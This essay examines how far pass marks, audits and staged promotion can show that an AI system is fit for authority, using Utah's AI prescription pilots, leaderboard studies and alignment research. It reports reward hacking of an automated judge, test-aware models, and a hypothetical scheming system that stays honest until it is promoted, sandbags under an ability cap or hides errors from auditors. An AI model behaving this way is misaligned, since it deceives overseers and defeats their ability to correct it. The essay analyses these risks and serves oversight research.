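Developers can also optimize a system by revising its written instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in commercial use whose tasks included identifying defects. One revision raised the share of its explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but it identified defects no more precisely than before. This is a single incident, but it is relevant to pass marks because the explanations only had to be good enough to pass.

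### How often automated judges pass failures

The city may use an AI judge because human auditors can't read every decision. The judge's false-pass rate, the share of failures it accepts, matters most for a pass mark.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often a judge model passes failed work by AI agents handling simulated customer-service requests. An agent may confirm a booking that failed, and a judge that reads only the conversation may mark the request as completed. A small judge model passed 17.3% of the failures with standard marking instructions, and 11.5% with instructions developed from examples whose true outcomes were known.

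The improvement comes from only three conversations. The first instructions seem to have led to about nine false passes in 52 failures, and the second to about six. The two judges did not differ significantly in overall agreement with the true outcomes. Larger judges may do better than either.

False-pass rates like these can still matter a great deal when most candidates are unfit. Suppose 10 of 100 systems deserve promotion, all 10 pass, and the city relies on one verdict for each system. At a false-pass rate of 17.3%, about 16 unfit systems also pass, so about 61% of the systems that pass are unfit. At 11.5%, about 10 unfit systems pass, and they make up about 51% of those that pass.

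Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that asking more AI judges can make them more likely to accept a wrong answer if they share blind spots. For example, a kind of wrong answer that fools each judge 70% of the time fools a majority of three judges 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90% of the time.

### Many entries on one leaderboard

Public leaderboards are promotion by ranking on a large scale. On Arena, the best known, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Customers and investors watch the results, so a higher place is worth money to a developer.

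*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of a model to Arena for their 2025 study, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, one copy ranked several places above the other. It also reports their warning about private testing, in which a developer tries several models before release and publishes only the one that did best.

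Small differences between models make this easy. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model on Arena beat the 20th only 58% of the time, and a typical pair of models had tens to hundreds of votes. With 100 votes, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 5 percentage points.

Hays and colleagues proved that entering copies of a model can help a developer even if every voter judges fairly and the developer does no private testing. Each copy gets its own set of votes, so each has its own chance of getting lucky. Suppose two developers have equally good models and luck affects each entry independently. If each developer has one entry, each comes first half the time. If one of them enters five copies instead, it comes first about 83% of the time. Hays and colleagues also proved that extra entries change the competition for everyone else only slightly when there are many votes. In simulations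 based on Arena data, one or a few copies were enough to improve some models' ranks substantially.

The proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, the models involved all get the lowest score among them. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and names copy A as the better one. If copy B scores higher by luck, both receive A's score. If A scores higher, it keeps its own score. The developer's best result is therefore A's score, roughly what it would have been without the second copy. A developer can still gain a little by breaking the rules, but the limit on that gain halves when the number of votes per pair quadruples.

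The city could protect its pass mark in a similar way, by asking developers to name their best version before the audit and letting only that version qualify. This would guard against copies and lucky variants, but not against an exploit that the best version already uses.

### What a cap leaves in place

These experiments support one part of the case for pass marks. A rule that gives no advantage to extreme scores should avoid some of the worst choices when the highest scores are the least reliable, as they were on the hardest problems in Yu and colleagues' study. The soft selection results for the robot arm also suggest this.

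Capping the reward at the pass mark doesn't remove the reward for a false pass. The wrong programs, the unsafe movements that looked safe and the explanations in the judge's favorite vocabulary only had to reach the pass mark. A lower pass mark would not have excluded them, and training on a pass/fail reward would make such outputs more common as long as they passed more often than real work.

None of these experiments trained copies of one model on the same flawed test, rewarding some for passing and others for outranking their rivals, and then compared their true quality. Such an experiment would need to try several different pass marks and use a second audit that played no part in training. The existing experiments also use short tasks with answers that researchers can check, such as arithmetic, code and moving objects, but there is no answer key for a task like running a city's budget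 for a year.

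## What can a pass prove about an AI that is to be given authority?

Utah is giving an AI system authority in stages, much as the imaginary city might. The system, built by the startup Doctronic, renews doctors' prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. State law normally lets only licensed professionals renew prescriptions, so Utah agreed not to enforce certain rules against the company for 12 months.

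The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. The parties signed their contract in October 2025.

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself, and doctors review all of them afterwards.
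3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

### What Doctronic has to pass

Utah's documents differ on what the 250 refers to. The contract counts patients. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the original rule as 250 prescriptions in total and says that the state has since changed it. Each group of medications now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026), a January 2026 report on the launch, had already described a count per medication category.

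The change matters because 250 prescriptions spread over 190 drugs average little more than one per drug. Under a single total, the system could have advanced on its record with blood-pressure pills and then renewed blood thinners without a doctor checking first. A missed interaction with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. The contract's drug list uses at least nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list could advance.

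Doctronic does not have to meet any published error rate. Its contract has it measure how often its system approves requests, how often doctors agree with the system and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but sets no figure for any of these. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that doctors were still checking every renewal. It said that the system must show "consistent safety" before the next phase, and the office decides whether it has. Doctronic therefore has to complete a minimum number of cases and then satisfy an official, which is not a bar in the sense used here.

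Utah's other pilots do have numerical pass marks. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, needs doctors to agree with its system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla Health's system prescribes acne creams and gels without a doctor's earlier prescription. The law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), reports that Nolla's system needs at least 95% agreement and must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient it should have referred to a doctor. Its early phases are shorter than Doctronic's. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives them as 100 patients with review beforehand and 400 with review afterwards.

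If a standard is unstated, developers have no exact cutoff to aim for, but outsiders can't tell whether officials relaxed it for a company they wanted to keep. The state partly addresses this through the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, which calls for companies to publish the benchmark results behind each move to a new phase.

### Five months of results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports figures the state released in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Out of 1,000 requests, these rates would give the following results:

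| What the system did | What the first doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought this overcautious | 87 |

A second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. The second doctor does not seem to have reviewed the first's approvals, so the extra review could only raise the figure. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's bar of 98%, although Doctronic's system handles a much wider range of drugs.

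A bar of 98% may also require more agreement than doctors have with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed among themselves. If two doctors agree on 91% of cases, a system that matches a reviewer on 98% was given easy cases or a lenient reviewer. The state now avoids this problem by asking companies to compare their systems' disagreement rate with a human baseline.

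Matching the human baseline still doesn't show that the AI is right. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about dizziness, the doctor would not know about it, and both could agree on the wrong answer.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticized the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation, and the state has since started one. An early status report, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents and rated the reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. It also mentioned an outside test that found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to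 mislead the system.

Before the pilot, the company claimed that the system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, Nolan reports. The company's proposal describes the study behind that figure, which covered 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals. The system's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of them, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Agreement on renewals later came out at 91%. The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different things, which is a good reason not to use one to forecast the other.

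The pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare described it, seven months after it began. The first 12-month term ran until October 2026, and the office must make a new decision for the pilot to continue beyond that.

### How much does a clean record rule out?

Suppose Doctronic's system had gone through 250 cases without a single error. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

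(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean cases | Failure rate that could remain |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A perfect first phase would therefore leave open a failure rate of up to 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Nolan that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. At 20,000 renewals, that rate would mean up to 240 failures. Most might be trivial, but the test can't show that. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, also objected in the same report that a small error rate can do real harm at scale.

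Real pass marks allow some errors, so passing them proves less. Legion's system can have up to four disagreements in its first 250 requests and still pass. With exactly four, the true disagreement rate could still be about 3.6%. A system whose true agreement rate is 97% has a 13% chance of passing, while one whose true rate is 99% has an 11% chance of failing.

The rule also counts only cases in which the failure could have happened. If 10 of Nolla's first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the system catches all 10, the sample size is 10, not 100, and the system's true rate of missed hard stops could still be as high as 26%. Even a pass with zero misses is weak evidence if the danger seldom arises during the test.

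Cases may not be independent either. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the state counts prescriptions, 250 of them might come from 150 people, and a mistake about one person's kidneys could affect all of that person's prescriptions.

The evidence also comes from the version that doctors reviewed. After the results on overcaution, Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but if the company changes the system after 250 clean cases, some of what those cases showed no longer applies. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors can make large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

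Later phases yield less evidence per case. If the system handles 2,000 renewals in a month and doctors check 10% of them, a fault that affects one renewal in 1,000 would cause about two errors on average, but the doctors would have only an 18% chance of seeing one. Nolan and Fierce Healthcare describe Doctronic's second phase as a 10% sample, although the contract requires doctors to check every case. If doctors checked only 10%, they would check only about 100 of the next 1,000 cases.

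As with retakes, a clean record is weaker evidence when many systems have been tried. If 20 systems each have a true failure rate of 1.2%, there is a 64% chance that at least one will handle its first 250 cases without a failure.

### Driving every day and governing once a decade

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is an absolute level of safety, and a car would not meet it merely by completing 250 trips. It is also stricter than matching the average driver's record, which includes drunk and reckless drivers.

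Even with a good standard, it is hard to prove that a self-driving car meets it. Suppose careful drivers have one fatal crash for every 200 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse. That would take 1,000 cars 12 years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Makers can reach a judgment sooner by using simulations and by counting near misses and minor collisions, which are much more common. But they have to assume that a car with few small accidents will also have few fatal ones.

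Driving is still a favourable case, because it consists of many similar decisions whose results are usually clear within seconds. Paying the city's invoices is another such case. If a system pays 30,000 of them correctly, that is good evidence that it gets fewer than one in 10,000 wrong.

A city council might make ten major decisions a year, such as whether to issue bonds or close a hospital. If an AI governor made them all and none failed, the record after one year would still be compatible with a failure rate of 26%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take about 300 decisions, or 30 years, and ruling out one in 10,000 would take 3,000 years. It might also take a decade to learn whether closing the hospital had been a mistake.

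The decisions also differ from one another more than invoices do. Thirty years of bond issues would be little evidence of how the system would handle a flood. So for rare and grave decisions, no pass mark based on a track record can show that an AI governor is safe. The city could instead test the system on 30,000 simulated floods, bankruptcies and riots. That would be enough cases, but the results would be informative only if the system treats a simulated flood as it would a real one.

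### A system with a reason to pass

Statistical arguments assume that the system behaves the same way before and after promotion. A system that schemes, pursuing its own goals while hiding them from the people in charge, would break this assumption.

Suppose such a system has goals that would be easier to reach if it controlled the city's money. Stealing from bills of under $5,000 would gain it little and probably prevent its promotion, while paying every bill correctly would put it in charge of contracts worth millions. It therefore has a reason to be honest early on and to stop being honest once the stakes are high enough. An honest system would produce the same record, so the city can't tell from a thousand correct payments which of the two it has. Raising or lowering the pass mark doesn't help as long as a scheming system can pass.

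Training on a flawed test can reward false passes by teaching a system a bad habit, which a careful audit might catch at any time. A scheming system is harder to catch because it can do the job well for as long as anyone is checking.

A pass proves less if an AI can tell when it is being tested, because it may behave better only then. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found that recognizing a test also changes behaviour. Special training cut the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13%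 to 0.4%, but models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they misbehaved less when they believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the test.

Those models are now far behind the best ones. More recent evidence on how well anyone can check for hidden goals comes from an October 2026 review by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of their training or safeguards. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

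If a system is safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm, its good record at a low stage is weak reassurance for promoting it, because better models and wider powers will remove that limit.

### Trusting a system with one task or with every task

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask how closely an AI's values must match ours before we should let it decide. The answer depends on how many kinds of decision we hand over.

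They start with a person and an AI that have the same values but different information. The person should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" the AI. In symbols,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t,

where X is any uncertain quantity, such as next year's tax revenue, E(X) is the AI's estimate of it, and E_π is the person's own expectation. If she learns that the AI expects revenue of at least $50 million, she must come to expect at least $50 million too. This has to hold for every quantity and every amount.

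The main theorem also allows their values to differ. Suppose the person learned exactly what the AI believes and wants. She can rationally hand over every decision only if, whenever she would then prefer one action to another, the AI would too. For example, if she would rather build a clinic than a stadium and the AI would rather build the stadium, there is a possible decision between just those two that she should keep for herself. The proof assumes a sufficiently rich set of possible decisions and treats both as perfectly consistent reasoners. Herrmann and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with real AI systems, whose goals are less clear.

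Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a person thinks rain is 50% likely, and the AI will say either 60% or 40%. She believes the AI is far too cautious, and that it always rains when the AI says 60% and never rains when the AI says 40%. She should let the AI decide whether to accept any simple bet on rain, because its choices will never be worse on average than her own. Yet she would sometimes disagree with it. If a bet pays 10 cents when it rains and loses 90 cents when it doesn't, the AI will refuse the bet even when it says 60%, but she would accept if she knew the AI had said 60%.

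Different values can also be tolerable in a limited task. Suppose an AI system schedules road repairs 8% more cheaply than city staff but wastes 2% by favouring one contractor. The city still saves about 6%. But the city would be unwise to conclude that the system should award a 20-year contract to run the water supply, where the same bias could do much more damage.

So a pass in one task can justify authority over that task, but it doesn't show that the system deserves authority in general. The paper adds that an AI's abilities change which decisions come up. A more capable system may have options that people lack, including sophisticated manipulation, and may start high-stakes negotiations that nobody would have started without it. Promotion also changes the decisions a system faces. At the second stage the city observed how the system dealt with small bills, but at the third stage it will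 face lobbyists, lawsuits and rival bidders. Even if its values stay the same, its record covers different decisions from the ones it will now make.

### Deferring to an AI that is only just capable enough

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research considers deference, the broadest kind of delegation, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks from AI and making strategic decisions. He thinks competition may force people to defer in a hurry. If so, he argues, it is safest to defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability the work requires.

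Less capable systems are less likely to be scheming, easier to oversee on any given task, and less able to seize power if something goes wrong. Greenblatt sees little need for more ability at the start, since systems no cleverer than top human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast. He expects extra ability beyond a certain level to make it harder to get a system to do what people want on tasks they can't check, and he thinks that level is probably not far above the minimum.

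This argument for a bar is separate from the one about exploits. On this view, the most capable system is the riskiest one that can do the job. Ranking by ability would select that system, and a random draw among those that pass would sometimes select it too. Greenblatt's rule would select a system near the bottom of the passing group. If the city's scores measured only ability, that would be the system that scored 78, and the one that scored 96 would be the last choice.

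He doesn't think the first systems need to be perfect, because he hopes they would improve their own alignment and judgment and those of their successors. He calls the range of starting points from which this would work a "Basin of Good Deference", and is fairly confident that something like it exists. He personally estimates that, with a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, the systems would have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. He also says that deferring in a rush carries huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better.

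The minimum is hard to set because nobody knows exactly which abilities the work needs. Greenblatt, for example, is unsure whether the systems would have to learn new things as well as top human experts do. The minimum may also rise, because the systems have to cope with rival AI projects that keep improving. A city might face a milder version of this problem if its suppliers and their lawyers used ever better AI to negotiate.

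The larger difficulty is that, for most of the essay, he openly assumes that people have dealt separately with scheming and anything else that could make tests very misleading, such as systems that behave differently because they know they are being tested. Choosing a weaker system makes scheming less likely but doesn't replace that work. A scheming system that knew about an upper limit on ability could also easily get under it by doing worse on purpose. The rule therefore helps most when people can already trust their tests.

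Greenblatt thinks people could defer to an AI on some tasks while keeping others under "control", meaning safeguards designed to work even if the AI is trying to defeat them. This fits well with the theorem, since authority is granted over particular tasks instead of every task.

### Promotion for each skill, with automatic demotion

If a pass is weak evidence of future performance, the city could keep testing and take authority away when the AI's performance drops. Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a detailed scheme of this kind in *The Digital Apprentice*. An AI agent holds a separate level of authority for each skill. At first it only observes. It then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposals that need approval before they take effect, and finally acts alone while people watch for exceptions.

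Promotion depends mainly on the correction rate, the share of recent outputs that a person had to correct. That rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. If a reliable quality score exists, enough outputs must also reach a set mark on it. A person must then approve the promotion. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises too far or the agent gets cases too different from earlier ones.

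The requirement to improve can exclude the better agent. If the limit is 5%, an agent whose correction rate falls from 10% to 4% qualifies, but one with a steady rate of 2% does not. An agent that never made a mistake could never advance. This gives developers a reason to submit systems that start badly. The city could avoid this by dropping the improvement condition and keeping the fixed limit.

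Weber and Taneja point out a more serious weakness, which is that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend planting errors to find out which. If reviewers catch only 60% of the planted errors, a correction rate of 2% suggests a true error rate of about 3.3%. Utah could test the doctors who review renewals in the same way, since one who has approved 200 in a row may read the next less carefully.

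Their experiment showed that switching methods could restore output quality after the topic changed. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and an AI judge. The average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930 and then returned to 0.957. This supports monitoring quality continuously, but the experiment did not test promotion or demotion, so it doesn't show that the rules for granting authority would pick the right agents.

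### The cliff at the point of demotion

Authority that can lapse limits how long a bad system stays in office, but it also requires the city to set a second pass mark, for keeping authority. Suppose the city audits its AI governor every month and demotes it the first time it scores below that mark. Luck varies each score with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The table compares a good system, whose average stays at 85, with one whose average has slipped to 65.

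| Demotion mark | Chance that the good system loses its authority within a year | Average time to demote the system that has slipped |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 87% | 1.2 months |
| 65 | 24% | 2.0 months |
| 60 | 7% | 3.2 months |

If the city also used its promotion mark of 75 for demotion, it would remove most good governors by bad luck. A mark of 60 protects them but leaves a failing system in charge for about two months longer. Weber and Taneja similarly base demotion on a rate over many outputs, so that ordinary variation doesn't move an agent up and down. Averaging several months would reduce the errors further but delay the response to a sudden failure.

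A second bar puts pressure on developers at every audit, not just before promotion. By then, a system close to losing its place may be running part of the city and have access to the records auditors use, so the easiest way to gain a point might be to leave a mistake unreported.

Utah's contract has a version of this problem. Doctronic must report any harm from a renewal that it "becomes aware" of, so a company worried about losing its permission has a reason not to look hard for harm. The state says that it verifies the key figures itself and that agreements give companies nothing to gain from passing fewer cases to doctors. The city could go further by penalizing hidden mistakes much more heavily than reported ones, and by reducing authority gradually. Cutting a system's spending limit from $5,000 to $4,000 after a poor month would give its developer less reason to hide an error than removing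 all of the system's authority at once.

Taking authority back also requires someone to take over. Utah can end an agreement at any time for any reason, and agreements expire unless the state renews them. Doctors would then go back to handling prescription renewals. A city that had dismissed its budget staff years before could not go back so easily, and council members might ignore a failed audit because they had no alternative. The power to demote an AI is most useful in the early stages, when the AI can do the least harm. Greenblatt defines full deference partly by the absence of control, because people would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be seriously misaligned. At that stage, a rule that ends the AI's authority after a bad audit would work only if the AI complied.
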